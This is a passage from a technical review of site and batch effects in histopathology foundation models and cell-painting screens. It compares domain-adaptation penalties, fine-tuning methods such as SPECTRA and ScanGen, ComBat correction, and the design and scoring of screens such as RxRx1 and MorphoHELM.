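| Linear classifier on original embeddings | 78.8% | 76.2% | 93.3% | 86.0% |
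| With Macenko normalisation | 76.2% | 72.3% | 95.2% | 90.3% |
| With class-wise MMD | 84.9% | 84.3% | 96.5% | 96.9% |
| Gain from MMD, in points | 6.0 | 8.1 | 3.2 | 10.8 |
| Gain with a 70/30 class mix at the target | 1.7 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 6.2 |

The gains were nearly as large on target tiles not used in the adaptation. They were much smaller when the target hospital had a more realistic, uneven mix of classes. Matching within classes should in theory handle this, but only if the provisional labels are accurate.

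When the researchers used four source hospitals and no target images, the gains for lung cancer fell to about 2 points. On whole slides, adaptation to the target raised accuracy by 2.1 to 12.0 points in three of the four combinations and lowered it by 0.9 points in the fourth.

The study doesn't establish how much of the improvement came from matching the hospitals. Adaptation changed weights inside the foundation model, while the comparison models had only a new linear classifier. A fairer control would fine-tune the same weights with $\lambda$ set to zero. In three of the four combinations, the adapted model beat a linear classifier trained at the target hospital, which suggests that fine-tuning helped in ways other than removing site differences.

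*AdaptMIL* (Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues, 2026), a later study of whole slides by the same group, included a control of this kind. They kept the foundation model frozen and trained a network that weights each slide's tiles and combines them into one prediction. They tested the penalties in two ways. The first added the penalty to ordinary training. The second used the penalty to make the tile embeddings more alike across hospitals while averaging all tiles equally, then froze that step and learned the tile weights from labelled source slides alone. The table gives the average balanced accuracy for classifying lung cancer subtypes at target hospitals, with UNI as the foundation model.

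| Penalty | Added to ordinary training | Two-stage training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 81.4% |
| MMD | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Class-wise MMD | 73.1% | 83.8% |
| CORAL | 73.0% | 85.2% |
| Domain-adversarial | 79.4% | 81.4% |

Across three foundation models, adding a penalty to ordinary training lowered accuracy in nine of 12 cases, by up to 20 points. Two-stage training improved on ordinary training in all 12. With UNI, matching the hospitals with MMD added 4.4 points to the two-stage procedure. The adversarial penalty added nothing to it.

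Adding a penalty can fail, possibly because the network could reduce the measured difference between hospitals by relying on a few similar tiles, without making the embeddings more robust. Consistent with this, the 50 most heavily weighted tiles received 2.8 times as much of the total weight with MMD as in ordinary training. The researchers caution that concentrated weights are not harmful in themselves, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

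Both studies used Macenko normalisation as the colour-based comparison. Neither tested randomly varying the stain during training, which had outperformed normalisation in earlier work, so they don't show whether matching hospitals is better than good augmentation.

A model can also adapt to unlabelled images by treating its own predictions as labels. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) reports improvements on Camelyon17-WILDS but none on RxRx1-WILDS. It attributes this to the test images in RxRx1 coming from many batches, while those in Camelyon17 come from one hospital and differ from the training data in a consistent way. A hospital that changes scanners or staining protocols may therefore need to adapt the model separately to each scanner or protocol.

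## Making pathology foundation models less sensitive to site

Training with a penalty usually produces a model for a single task. Developers who start from a foundation model can instead try to make its embeddings depend less on the site, which would help every classifier trained on them. Pretraining on more slides might be enough. If it isn't, developers can correct the embeddings afterwards or fine-tune the foundation model.

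### Pretraining on more slides

A model pretrained on many stains and scanners might rely less on any one of them, and some evidence supports this. Ebbert and Della Corte cite Kömen and colleagues' comparison of 20 foundation models, in which robustness and the amount of pretraining data had a correlation of 0.692.

The table shows the same tendency in seven models. The last column gives the robustness index, averaged over PathoROB's three datasets. This index is the share of informative neighbours that match a tile in biology instead of site. The scores come from three papers that ran this benchmark: *Atlas 2* (Alber, Milbich and colleagues, 2026), *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) and *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*.

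| Model | Pretraining data | Average robustness index |
|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 40 million tiles | 0.48 |
| Phikon-v2 | 460 million tiles | 0.47 |
| UNI | 100,000 slides | 0.60 |
| UNI2-h | over 350,000 slides | 0.76 |
| Virchow | 1.5 million slides | 0.81 |
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million slides | 0.86 |
| Atlas 2 | 5.5 million slides | 0.93 |

Phikon-v2 is an exception, since it was trained on more than ten times as much data as Phikon and scored no better. Midnight-12k is another, since it was pretrained only on TCGA yet scored 0.76, while Prov-GigaPath, which has more than a billion parameters, scored 0.62.

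Atlas 2 is the best evidence that training on more slides makes a model less sensitive to site. But its developers also enlarged the network and changed the training method, so the extra slides may not explain the whole improvement over its predecessor, which scored 0.85. All 5.5 million slides came from three institutions, so the number of slides is a poor measure of how many laboratories' methods the training data cover.

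Larger networks don't seem to help much by themselves. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) compared 12 pathology foundation models with two older image networks, ResNet18 and ResNet50. They trained linear classifiers on the frozen models for four tasks, mostly detecting tumour, then distorted the test images in 11 ways. For each distortion, they used software to find the version that did the most harm within a set limit. They repeated the search with higher limits and averaged the AUROC across all limits.

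The foundation models were generally more robust than the ResNets. Noise, brightness changes and compression reduced performance most, with average AUROCs of about 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.6 to 0.75 for stain changes. The correlation between robustness and the number of parameters was only 0.15 to 0.55, depending on the dataset, and gains in robustness levelled off at around 300 to 600 million parameters.

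In a second test, the researchers grouped images with similar embeddings and held out one group at a time, so that the test images looked unlike the training images. The larger and mid-sized foundation models lost about 0.07 in AUROC, while some of the smaller or older networks lost up to 0.36. Model size again correlated only weakly with performance (0.22), and the correlation was not statistically significant.

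These results don't contradict the correlation with pretraining data, because a large network can have a small training set. Yajnik and colleagues conclude that the diversity of the data matters more than the size of the network, but they did not measure diversity. Their tests also differ from a change of hospital, because the distortions were artificial and the groups of similar images may have differed in tissue as well as in preparation.

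More data has not removed the site signal either. Grisi and colleagues tested 20 models, and a simple probe identified the hospital with at least 91% accuracy for all of them. In 13 of the 20, biology still outweighed the site signal for a typical Camelyon tile. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) therefore overstates the problem for the best models when it summarises earlier studies as finding that the models' features encode the medical centre and scanner more prominently than the biology.

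### Correcting embeddings with ComBat

The cheapest repair leaves the foundation model alone and adjusts its output. ComBat, which Johnson, Li and Rabinovic published in 2007 for measurements of gene activity, assumes that each site shifts and stretches every number in the embedding. For number $j$ in the embedding of image $i$ from site $s$, the model is

$$z_{ij}=\alpha_j+x_i^\top\beta_j+\gamma_{sj}+\delta_{sj}\,\varepsilon_{ij}$$

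Here $\alpha_j$ is the overall average, $x_i$ contains known biological facts such as the diagnosis, and $\beta_j$ is their effect. The site's shift is $\gamma_{sj}$, its scale is $\delta_{sj}$, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the remaining variation between images. ComBat estimates these terms, removes the shift and scale, and keeps the rest:

$$z^*_{ij}=\frac{z_{ij}-\alpha_j-x_i^\top\beta_j-\gamma_{sj}}{\delta_{sj}}+\alpha_j+x_i^\top\beta_j$$

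Suppose the overall average is 5, the diagnosis has no effect, and the site has a shift of 2 and a scale of 1.5. A value of 10 becomes (10 − 5 − 2)/1.5 + 5 = 7. Shifts and scales estimated from a few slides are unreliable, so ComBat pulls each number's shift towards the site's average shift, and does the same for the scales.

To correct images from a new hospital, a developer needs enough of them to estimate that hospital's shifts and scales. A single slide is not enough. The hospital's mix of patients also matters. Suppose one number in the embedding is 1 for every cancer slide and 0 for every normal slide, with no technical difference between hospitals. If 90% of A's slides and 10% of B's show cancer, the averages are 0.9 and 0.1. Without the diagnoses, ComBat treats this gap as a site effect and moves both averages to 0.5:

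| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer slides from A | 1 | 0.6 |
| Normal slides from A | 0 | −0.4 |
| Cancer slides from B | 1 | 1.4 |
| Normal slides from B | 0 | 0.4 |

The gap between the lowest cancer value and the highest normal value shrinks from 1 to 0.2. Giving ComBat the diagnoses would prevent this, but at a new hospital the classifier still has to predict them. When site and diagnosis coincide completely, ComBat cannot separate $\gamma$ from $\beta$.

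Carretero and colleagues tested ComBat in their whole-slide experiment, in which they gradually strengthened the correlation between hospital and label in the training data. They scored each classifier by its average balanced accuracy across all correlation strengths. ComBat lowered this score in 34 of 48 combinations of foundation model, classifier and dataset, and the average change was −0.63 points.

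ComBat's effect depended heavily on the dataset. On Camelyon16, it raised the score in nine of 12 combinations, by up to 7.8 points. On TCGA breast cancer, it lowered the score in 11 of 12. The largest losses were for CONCH and KEEP, the two models that had performed best under the correlation before correction. One combination with KEEP fell from 85.7% to 77.2%. These embeddings may have had little harmful site signal to remove, in which case the correction would mainly have removed useful information. The estimates may also have been poor because there were only 39 slides of the rarer tumour type.

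Other corrections may work better. In *fmMAP*, Nguyen and Ho (2026) transformed the embeddings of eight foundation models, and all eight then counted as robust on the robustness index. The transformation made the site harder to predict and the tissue type easier. But Ebbert and Della Corte report that Kömen and colleagues still saw performance drop between centres after combining stain normalisation with batch correction.

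Filiot and colleagues found some support for the idea that scanners mainly shift embeddings. They plotted H-optimus-0 embeddings of the same 225 tiles of colorectal cancer from seven scanners, and the seven clouds of points had similar shapes but lay in different places. They still argue that correcting the output isn't enough, because fine-tuning improved the network's matching of tissue across scanners in its intermediate layers as well as at its output. This shows where fine-tuning changed the network, but they did not test whether a simple correction could have worked as well.

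### Distilling a smaller model

In distillation, a small student network learns to reproduce the output of a large teacher. Developers mainly use it to save computing time, but the student can also be more robust than its teacher. On the Camelyon tiles, Grisi and colleagues found a median margin of 0.17 for H0-mini and 0.05 for its teacher, H-optimus-0. The site dominated for 18% of tiles with H0-mini and 32% with H-optimus-0. H0-mini identified tumour slightly less accurately (96.9% against 98.2%).

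This advantage did not extend to PathoROB as a whole. Filiot and colleagues measured almost the same average index for the two models (0.814 for H0-mini and 0.811 for H-optimus-0), and H0-mini scored lower on the TCGA data. It is also unclear why a student would be more robust than its teacher. A smaller network may be unable to reproduce every detail of the teacher's output, including some traces of the site, but these comparisons don't test that.

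Distillation looks more useful for passing on robustness that a teacher already has. Alber and colleagues distilled Atlas 2, which has two billion parameters, into models with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Both were more robust than the models from other developers in their comparison. Small networks can therefore be robust, although training these two first required a large one. Filiot and colleagues list the need for a robust teacher and the computing cost as drawbacks of distillation.

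### Matching the same tissue across scanners and stains

Fine-tuning can target the site signal more directly if developers have images of the same tissue stained or scanned in different ways. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* introduced SPECTRA in November 2026. This method trains a foundation model to recognise a piece of tissue whatever the stain or scanner. Unlike the penalties that make embeddings from different hospitals alike, it compares images of the same patient's tissue, so differences between patients don't affect the comparison.

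The images come from PLISM, a public dataset made from a block of samples of 46 human tissue types. It contains 91 whole-slide images of consecutive sections from the block, one for every combination of 13 H&E staining protocols and seven scanners. A later version aligns the images and divides each into tiles at the same 16,278 locations. At each location, tiles with the same stain but different scanners show exactly the same section. Tiles with different stains come from neighbouring sections, so the tissue is the same but the individual cells may differ.

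SPECTRA's developers kept two scanners and three stains out of training. The other five scanners and ten stains gave 50 combinations to train on. Each training step works as follows:

1. The software picks two of the 50 combinations, such as stain 1 on scanner A and stain 2 on scanner B.
2. It picks 900 locations and takes the tile at each location from both combinations, which gives 1,800 tiles.
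3. For every tile from the first combination, the network must find the matching location among the 900 tiles from the second. It then does the same in the other direction.

All 900 candidates share one stain and one scanner, so the network cannot use either to identify the match. If the wrong candidates came from other combinations of stain and scanner, the network could rule out many of them by colour, as described earlier for self-supervised pretraining.

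The loss is similar to the contrastive loss used there. Let $z_{a,i}$ be the embedding of location $i$ under combination $a$, scaled to length 1. Leaving out some weights, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2T}\sum_{(a,b)}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log\frac{\exp(z_{a,i}^\top z_{b,i}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{T}\exp(z_{a,i}^\top z_{b,j}/\tau)}$$

where $T$ is 900, the first sum covers both directions, and $\tau$ is 0.07. The small $\tau$ magnifies differences in similarity. If the match has a similarity of 0.9 and every other candidate 0.5, the match counts about 300 times as much as any one of the others. But there are 899 others, so the match receives only about 25% of the total, and the loss is 1.38. If the others fall to 0.3, its share rises to 85%, and the loss falls to 0.16.

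The formula omits weights that treat candidates of the same tissue type differently. The developers tested these weights on five models, and in four of them the weights made little difference to the robustness index. The developers apply the loss with equal weight to the model's own summary of each tile and to a pooled version of its outputs for small patches of the tile.

Changing all of a foundation model's weights would be expensive and might damage what it had learned. SPECTRA keeps them fixed and trains low-rank adapters, known as LoRA. For a weight matrix $W$, the adapter adds the product of two thin matrices:

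$$W'=W+BA$$

If $W$ has 1,024 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 4.2 million weights. With SPECTRA's rank of 32, $B$ is 1,024 × 32 and $A$ is 32 × 4,096, so together they contain about 164,000 weights, or 3.9% as many as $W$. After training, the developers add $BA$ to $W$ permanently, so the adapted model is no slower than the original.

### What SPECTRA gained

The developers adapted seven models, with three training runs for each. The table shows the models' results before and after adaptation. The AUROC is an average over 38 slide-level tasks from the CPTAC project, such as predicting mutations. Calibration error measures how far a classifier's confidence differs from its accuracy, so lower is better.

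| Model | Robustness index | AUROC, CPTAC tasks | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.470 → 0.836 | 0.649 → 0.687 | 3.8 → 3.9 |
| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 0.600 → 0.888 | 0.660 → 0.678 | 5.8 → 4.4 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 → 0.907 | 0.675 → 0.698 | 3.9 → 4.5 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 → 0.908 | 0.664 → 0.690 | 2.9 → 3.8 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.800 → 0.906 | 0.673 → 0.690 | 4.0 → 3.5 |
| Virchow | 0.815 → 0.890 | 0.661 → 0.684 | 4.5 → 4.0 |
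| Virchow2 | 0.861 → 0.909 | 0.679 → 0.688 | 4.0 → 4.5 |

The least robust models improved the most, and six of the seven ended up with an index close to 0.9. Most of the improvement came from Camelyon, where Phikon-v2's index rose from 0.02 to 0.78.

The gains in the index are somewhat inflated because the developers also used PathoROB to decide when to stop training. They measured the index every 50 steps and chose a version of the model from when the index was near its peak. Each measurement includes some chance variation, so choosing a high one tends to select a score that chance has raised. Because data from PathoROB's hospitals influenced this choice, they no longer provide an independent test of how well the model works on data from unfamiliar hospitals.

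For Phikon-v2, the inflation is probably small compared with the gain of 0.366. In a separate run with larger batches, the same model still scored 0.824 after 750 steps, far more than the 200 after which the developers usually stopped. Inflation matters more for small differences, such as those used to rank the six models that finished between 0.888 and 0.909.

The other benchmarks did not influence the stopping point. The average AUROC on the CPTAC tasks rose for all seven models, by 0.009 to 0.038. On a benchmark for predicting gene activity from tissue images, the average correlation between predicted and measured values also rose for all seven, but by at most 0.017. Virchow's gain on this benchmark was within the variation between runs.

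The developers also tested matching on PLISM images with at least one unfamiliar scanner or stain. When only the scanner differed, the adapted models found the right tile among 256 candidates at least 99% of the time, compared with 75–98% before adaptation. When only the stain differed, they found it 88–93% of the time, compared with 56–83% before. The tissue locations had appeared in training, so the test did not cover unfamiliar tissue.

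Averages can hide losses on particular tasks. For linear classifiers trained on tiles from Camelyon17-WILDS, the score (a class-averaged measure of accuracy) rose from 89.8 to 98.6 with Virchow2 but fell from 98.2 to 91.6 with OpenMidnight 1.1. It changed by 1.2 points or less with the other five models.

### What SPECTRA may have lost

Calibration worsened for four of the seven models, which matters when doctors act on a classifier's predicted probability. However, much of the increase in calibration error came from one breast cancer dataset, BRACS, which has only 570 test images in seven classes. Without BRACS, the average error rose only for Midnight-12k and UNI2-h. The largest single increase, from 8.4 to 23.4 points with UNI2-h, was on a dataset with 132 test images.

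The most consistent losses were on TCGA-uniform, where a classifier must distinguish 32 cancer types. The developers tested seven models with three kinds of classifier. The score fell in 20 of the 21 combinations, by an average of 5.0 points in those 20.

These losses may have occurred because SPECTRA removed a shortcut. Many TCGA sites supplied only one type of cancer, so a model could identify the cancer by recognising the site. If SPECTRA removed that shortcut, the earlier scores were too high. But SPECTRA may also have removed information about the tissue. For example, it treats neighbouring sections as if they showed identical tissue, which could teach a model to ignore small but real differences between them. SPECTRA's developers acknowledge that their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

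Another of their results is harder to explain by the loss of a shortcut. In PathoROB's TCGA data, where site and cancer type don't correlate, the share of a tile's neighbours with the same cancer type still fell by 1 to 3 points in every model. Nearest-neighbour classification accuracy on these data changed less consistently, from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 0.9. A more informative test would compare the original and adapted models on the same cancer types from sites left out of training. If the losses came only from losing the shortcut, the adapted models should do at least as well as the originals on those sites.

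PLISM also limits what SPECTRA can correct. All the sections came from one block at one institution, so the dataset has no examples of the same tissue fixed after different delays or for different lengths of time. The model learns to ignore differences in stain and scanner, but other parts of the site signature may remain.

### Fine-tuning with an undisclosed method

Filiot and colleagues at the company Waiv published similar results in July 2026. They fine-tuned ten foundation models and raised the average robustness index from 0.72 to 0.87. Five of these models are also in the SPECTRA study, and the two groups' scores for them after fine-tuning differ by at most 0.03.

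Their analysis of Phikon-v2 helps explain why Camelyon scores improve so much. Three of the five Camelyon hospitals used the same scanner model, and the original embeddings of their tiles formed a single cloud. The other two hospitals each used a different scanner, and their embeddings formed separate clouds. This suggests that much of the apparent hospital signature in these embeddings comes from the scanner. When the researchers grouped the embeddings automatically, the groups matched the hospitals moderately well (0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and did not match the presence of tumour at all (0.00). After fine-tuning, the scores were 0.01 for hospital and 0.67 for tumour. None of the five hospitals had contributed images to the fine-tuning.

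The average score on 63 slide-level tasks also rose for all ten models, and prediction of gene activity improved for nine. Filiot and colleagues suggest that stain and scanner differences act as noise for a classifier, so removing them makes the tissue signal easier to use. Calibration worsened for five of the ten models but improved for UNI2-h and Midnight-12k, the two for which SPECTRA's losses were clearest. Poorer calibration may therefore depend on the details of the fine-tuning rather than being an inevitable result of making a model more robust.

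The method worked better for some models than for others. The original Phikon's index reached only 0.63 on average, and on Camelyon it rose from 0.01 to just 0.24. It is hard to know why, because the paper doesn't disclose the training images, the loss or which weights changed. Other developers can download two of the fine-tuned models, Phaet (from Phikon-v2) and Mascaret (from Midnight-12k), but they can't apply the method to their own models. SPECTRA's developers, by contrast, have published their code.

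Matched images may not be essential. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained a similar small adapter with strong image augmentation. Models that used the adapter showed fewer signs of dataset-specific information, but the researchers conclude only that the features "may" be more robust across domains.

### Removing scanner differences for one task

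Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, had earlier used matched scans to train a classifier for a single task, predicting EGFR mutations in lung cancer. Their method, ScanGen, keeps the foundation model frozen and passes its embeddings through a small network $h$ before the classifier. Along with the usual classification loss, $h$ minimises

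$$(1-\alpha)\,d\big(h(x_m^{1}),h(x_m^{2})\big)^2+\alpha\max\big(0,\,r-d(h(x_m^{1}),h(x_n^{1}))\big)^2$$

$x_m^1$ and $x_m^2$ are embeddings of specimen $m$ from two scanners, $x_n^1$ is a different specimen from the first scanner, and $d$ is the distance between embeddings. The first term pulls together scans of the same specimen. The second pushes apart different specimens from the same scanner until their distance reaches $r$. Without it, $h$ could make the first term zero by giving every specimen the same output.

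The researchers scanned 323 lung cancer specimens on six scanners and used 54 specimens for training with this loss, 45 for choosing settings and 224 for testing. They measured scanner sensitivity by dividing the standard deviation of the six predictions for a specimen by the absolute value of their mean.

| Foundation model | Variation between scanners | AUROC for EGFR mutation |
|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.389 → 0.121 | 0.738 → 0.768 |
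| UNI | 0.401 → 0.318 | 0.733 → 0.744 |
| Virchow | 0.443 → 0.206 | 0.744 → 0.758 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.450 → 0.414 | 0.736 → 0.770 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.324 → 0.215 | 0.821 → 0.835 |

Variation fell for all five models, but a classifier could seem less sensitive to the scanner on this measure just because its raw outputs had moved away from 0, which corresponds to a 50% probability. Outputs of 0.1 and 0.3 give a variation of 0.5, while outputs of 2.1 and 2.3 give about 0.05, although both pairs differ by 0.2. The gains in AUROC don't have this problem, but they are small for a test set of 224 specimens.

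ScanGen needs less computing than fine-tuning a foundation model, but a developer has to repeat the training for each new task. Its results also depend on which scanners are available. Carloni and colleagues found that sensitivity to the scanner fell as they added scanners to the training data, but improved little beyond five. With three, variation across all six test scanners was still 27% lower than without ScanGen. The least successful combinations most often included two Leica Aperio models, the AT2 and the GT450, while the best always included the GT450 and a Hamamatsu machine. A laboratory collecting matched scans should therefore choose machines that produce clearly different images.

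## Designing and scoring cell-imaging experiments across batches

Pathology archives are usually already confounded when researchers receive them, but researchers who run a cell screen choose the wells, plates and runs for each treatment. They can therefore prevent much of the confounding that other methods try to undo. They can also test a model by checking whether it recognises a treatment in images from another run or laboratory.

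### Why screens are prone to confounding

As a rough approximation, a measurement from one well is a sum:

$$y = t + w + b + \varepsilon$$

Here $t$ is the effect of the treatment, $w$ the effect of the well's position, $b$ the effect of the batch and $\varepsilon$ random variation. If a treatment always occupies the same well position, its replicates can be used to estimate only the sum $t + w$, not $t$ alone. Suppose wells at one position read 2 units too high because they lose water. An inactive drug always placed there will seem to have an effect of 2 on every plate, and extra replicates will only make the error look more reliable. If another inactive drug occupies that position on a different set of plates, the two drugs will seem to have the same effect.

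In *Three million images and morphological profiles of cells*, Chandrasekaran, Cimini and colleagues (2024) treated cells with compounds, disabled genes in them, or made them overexpress genes. Replicates of the same compound or disabled gene mostly shared a well position, while replicates of the same overexpressed gene mostly did not. The overexpressed genes were the hardest to distinguish from controls, but this became easier when the researchers compared only replicates in the same position. Position effects had probably made the effects of the compounds and disabled genes look stronger than they were.

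A similar problem arises when a treatment occurs in only one batch, because we can estimate only $t + b$ from its images. Batch effects can also imitate biology. Koh and colleagues give the example of a more concentrated culture medium, which can make cells multiply just as more active growth genes do.

### Varying the layout

The most direct remedy is to put each treatment in a different, random position on every replicate plate, so that position adds scatter instead of a constant error. If position errors have a standard deviation of 2 units, averaging over four random positions reduces it to 2/√4 = 1. Replicates agree less with one another than under a fixed layout, so a randomised screen can look less reproducible even though its estimates are more accurate.

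A layout can also protect one specific comparison. In *Disease phenotypic screening in neuron-glia cocultures identifies blockers of inflammatory neurodegeneration*, researchers tested each compound on brain cells with and without LPS, a bacterial molecule that causes inflammation. They put both conditions on the same plate in a chequerboard pattern, so that a difference between plates would affect both sides of the comparison. Within each condition, they assigned each compound to a random well.

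If full randomisation is impractical, researchers can at least limit edge effects. Chandrasekaran and colleagues placed each pair of compounds with the same target either in the outer two rows and columns or further in. This stops an edge effect from making the two look different, but it could make two outer compounds look alike. The layout also lets researchers analyse the inner wells alone.

The company Recursion left the outermost 76 of the 384 wells on each plate unused in RxRx1, a dataset it built to study batch effects. Sypetkowski, Rezanejad and colleagues (2023) describe the design in *RxRx1*. Recursion ran the same experiment 51 times, at least a week apart, in four types of human cell. Each run used four plates to test 1,108 siRNAs, short RNA molecules that each reduce the activity of a target gene. Recursion randomized positions on every plate, but for operational reasons it kept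 the siRNAs in four fixed groups of 277, one per plate.

Because of this grouping, software that works out which group is on a plate can narrow the options for each well from 1,108 treatments to 277. Each treatment also appears only once on the plate, so the software can rule out treatments it has already assigned to other wells. Koh and colleagues advise against using this structure, because it raises accuracy without making the model better at recognising treatments in new runs.

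### Controls and shared reference compounds

Untreated control wells on every plate let researchers estimate the plate's effect and subtract it from measurements from the treated wells. More control wells make the estimate more precise. Researchers should spread the controls across the plate, because controls confined to one column would also reflect that column's position effect.

Controls take up wells that could otherwise hold test compounds. In *Cell painting and thermal proteome profiling for inference of drug targets*, each plate held about 133 test compounds in duplicate, seven reference compounds in duplicate and 22 DMSO wells, so controls took up about 12% of the wells in use. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used 64 of 384 wells, or 17%, for DMSO alone on their compound plates.

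Unlike untreated wells, reference compounds with known effects can show whether a batch changed the cells' response to treatment, for example because a drug had lost strength. The Broad Institute's *Dataset Overview* lists eight such compounds for every sample plate in JUMP Cell Painting. JUMP's shared plate of 302 compounds takes up more space but shows how a wide range of responses differs between batches. Chandrasekaran and colleagues recommend that other groups include shared sets like this in their large screens.

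RxRx1 provides some evidence on how local the controls need to be. Sypetkowski and colleagues standardised the brightness of each channel in several ways, then trained a network to identify the siRNA in runs it had not seen.

| Images used to set the brightness scale | Accuracy on new runs |
|---|---|
| The whole dataset | 60.8% |
| Controls from the same run | 68.4% |
| Controls from the same plate | 73.4% |
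| All images from the same plate | 73.4% |
| Each image on its own | 75.1% |

Controls from the same plate were more useful than controls pooled over a run. Using all of a plate's images worked as well as using only its controls, probably because every plate held a large and varied set of treatments. Controls should matter more when one plate contains mostly strong treatments and another mostly weak ones, because the plates' averages would then differ for biological reasons.

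### Repeating treatments across runs and laboratories

Replicates within one run share its batch effect $b$, so comparing them can't separate $t$ from $b$. Comparing replicates across runs can, and training on them also helps a model learn which traits stay constant. When Sypetkowski and colleagues trained on only three runs of HUVEC (umbilical vein) cells, accuracy on new HUVEC runs was 39.5%, compared with 84.2% when they trained on 16 HUVEC runs and 17 runs of other cell types. Adding only runs of other cell types can also help. For U2OS, a bone cancer line, accuracy rose from 2.8% with three U2OS training runs to 26.1% when they added 30 runs of other cell types.

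Repeating a screen multiplies the number of plates it needs. The 5,259 compounds in the proteome profiling study would fill about 40 plates at 133 per plate, and repeating the test on an independent cell culture brought the total to 80. Adding laboratories increases technical variation. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used a single facility to make biological effects easier to detect, and acknowledge that this may make models trained on the data generalise less well.

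JUMP chose breadth, with its partners exchanging compounds and running about five replicates of each, one or two at each of three to five sites, according to *Unleashing the potential of cell painting assays*. One partner tested the compounds at 0.625 µM and the others at 10 µM. Differences between that partner's results and the others' therefore mix technical effects with the effect of dose, and comparing the same compounds across sites can't separate the two.

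Coverage is thinner in subsets of the data. In the three laboratories that used the same microscope model, Arevalo and colleagues counted 82,278 compounds, of which about 15,000 had only one replicate. Researchers can't test whether a model recognises these compounds in another batch, because there is no second replicate to compare.

### Scoring by retrieval

Retrieval tests rank images by how similar their embeddings are to that of a query image. A correct match is one that received the same treatment as the query in replicate retrieval, or a different compound that acts on cells in the same way in mechanism retrieval. Neither test requires training a classifier, but a model can score well on either by picking up a batch signature if the correct matches come from the query's own batch.

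MorphoHELM, the benchmark by Hayir and colleagues, limits this by excluding some candidates. Suppose the query is a well treated with drug X in laboratory 1, run 1, position C5, and these are the five most similar wells:

| Rank | Treatment | Laboratory | Run | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 1 | 1 | C5 |
| 2 | Y | 1 | 2 | C5 |
| 3 | X | 1 | 2 | F9 |
| 4 | Z | 2 | 3 | C5 |
| 5 | X | 2 | 3 | H12 |

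The benchmark's four levels give different results for this query:

| Level | Wells excluded | Nearest remaining well | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | none | rank 1, drug X | yes |
| Not same batch | run 1 | rank 2, drug Y | no |
| Not same laboratory | laboratory 1 | rank 4, drug Z | no |
| Not same well position | position C5 | rank 3, drug X | yes |

In this example, the match at the first level could come from the drug, the run or the position. The wrong matches at the next two levels both came from C5, which suggests that position has a strong influence.

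Hayir and colleagues trace the practice to early benchmarks on BBBC021, a public collection of 13,200 images of breast cancer cells from ten batches. Researchers commonly use a subset with 103 treatments, grouped by mechanism into 12 classes. Koh and colleagues note that each batch contained only a small share of the treatments. If most of the treatments in a batch have the same mechanism, a model can find the right mechanism just by recognising the batch. Restricting matches to other batches removes this advantage.

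### Checking the RxRx1 figures

Hayir and colleagues cite RxRx1 to show why such restrictions matter, but the original papers do not support their comparison. They write that the original benchmark did not separate batches and produced accuracies above 80%, which fell to around 40% in RxRx1-WILDS, a later version with held-out batches. However, Sypetkowski and colleagues also held out whole runs in the original benchmark, and the two versions differ in much more than the split.

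| | RxRx1 | RxRx1-WILDS |
|---|---|---|
| Colour channels | 6 | 3 |
| Image size in pixels | 512 × 512 | 256 × 256 |
| Training images per well | 2 | 1 |
| Network | DenseNet-161 | ResNet-50 |
| Accuracy on runs included in training | 91.1% | 39.8% |
| Accuracy on new runs | 75.1% | 29.9% |

Koh and colleagues obtained the figure of about 40% by moving one image of each test well into the training set and testing on the other, so it is not the result for held-out batches. Holding out runs lowered accuracy by 16 points in the original version and by about 10 in WILDS. Accuracy was much lower in WILDS even on familiar runs, so most of the difference in accuracy between the versions must have other causes, such as the smaller images and missing channels. The drop of about 10 points in WILDS also includes the effect of leakage between two images of the same well, so it doesn't measure the effect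 of the run alone.

In the original version, adaptive batch normalisation reduced the loss of accuracy on new runs, raising accuracy to 87.1%. It rescales the network's internal values using averages from the run it is processing, so it needs a set of unlabelled images from that run. It probably also benefits from RxRx1's design, in which every run has the same treatments, so differences between the averages of runs in the same cell type are mostly technical.

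Using adversarial training to make the run unrecognisable was less useful. A probe identified the run 59.2% of the time with the ordinary network but only 1.8% with the adversarial one, no better than guessing among 51 runs. However, accuracy on new runs fell from 75.1% to 71.2%. In plots of the embeddings, images from unfamiliar runs still formed separate groups, which may explain the drop.

Researchers still use both versions. *Adversarial Batch Representation Augmentation for Batch Correction in High-Content Cellular Screening* (2026) treats them as separate benchmarks. An accuracy figure for "RxRx1" is hard to interpret unless the version is clear.

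### What MorphoHELM found at each level

Hayir and colleagues compared neural networks with CellProfiler, software that measures predefined traits such as cell size, shape and texture. They used JUMP data for most tests and applied the same processing to every method's output. Performance generally fell as the restrictions became stricter.

Mechanism retrieval came closest to failing. The test covered 1,845 compounds with 698 mechanisms. For each compound, the researchers took the most similar 1% of the others and counted how many shared its mechanism. If $a$ of the retrieved compounds share it and $b$ do not, while $c$ of the remaining compounds share it and $d$ do not, the odds ratio is

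$$OR = \frac{ad}{bc}$$

Suppose ten other compounds share the mechanism and three of them are among the 18 retrieved. The odds ratio is (3 × 1,819)/(15 × 7), or about 52, where 1 would mean no enrichment. Hayir and colleagues then checked whether fewer than 5% of random selections did as well. When matches had to come from another laboratory, fewer than 5% of compounds passed this test with any model. They conclude that the models were barely better than guessing.

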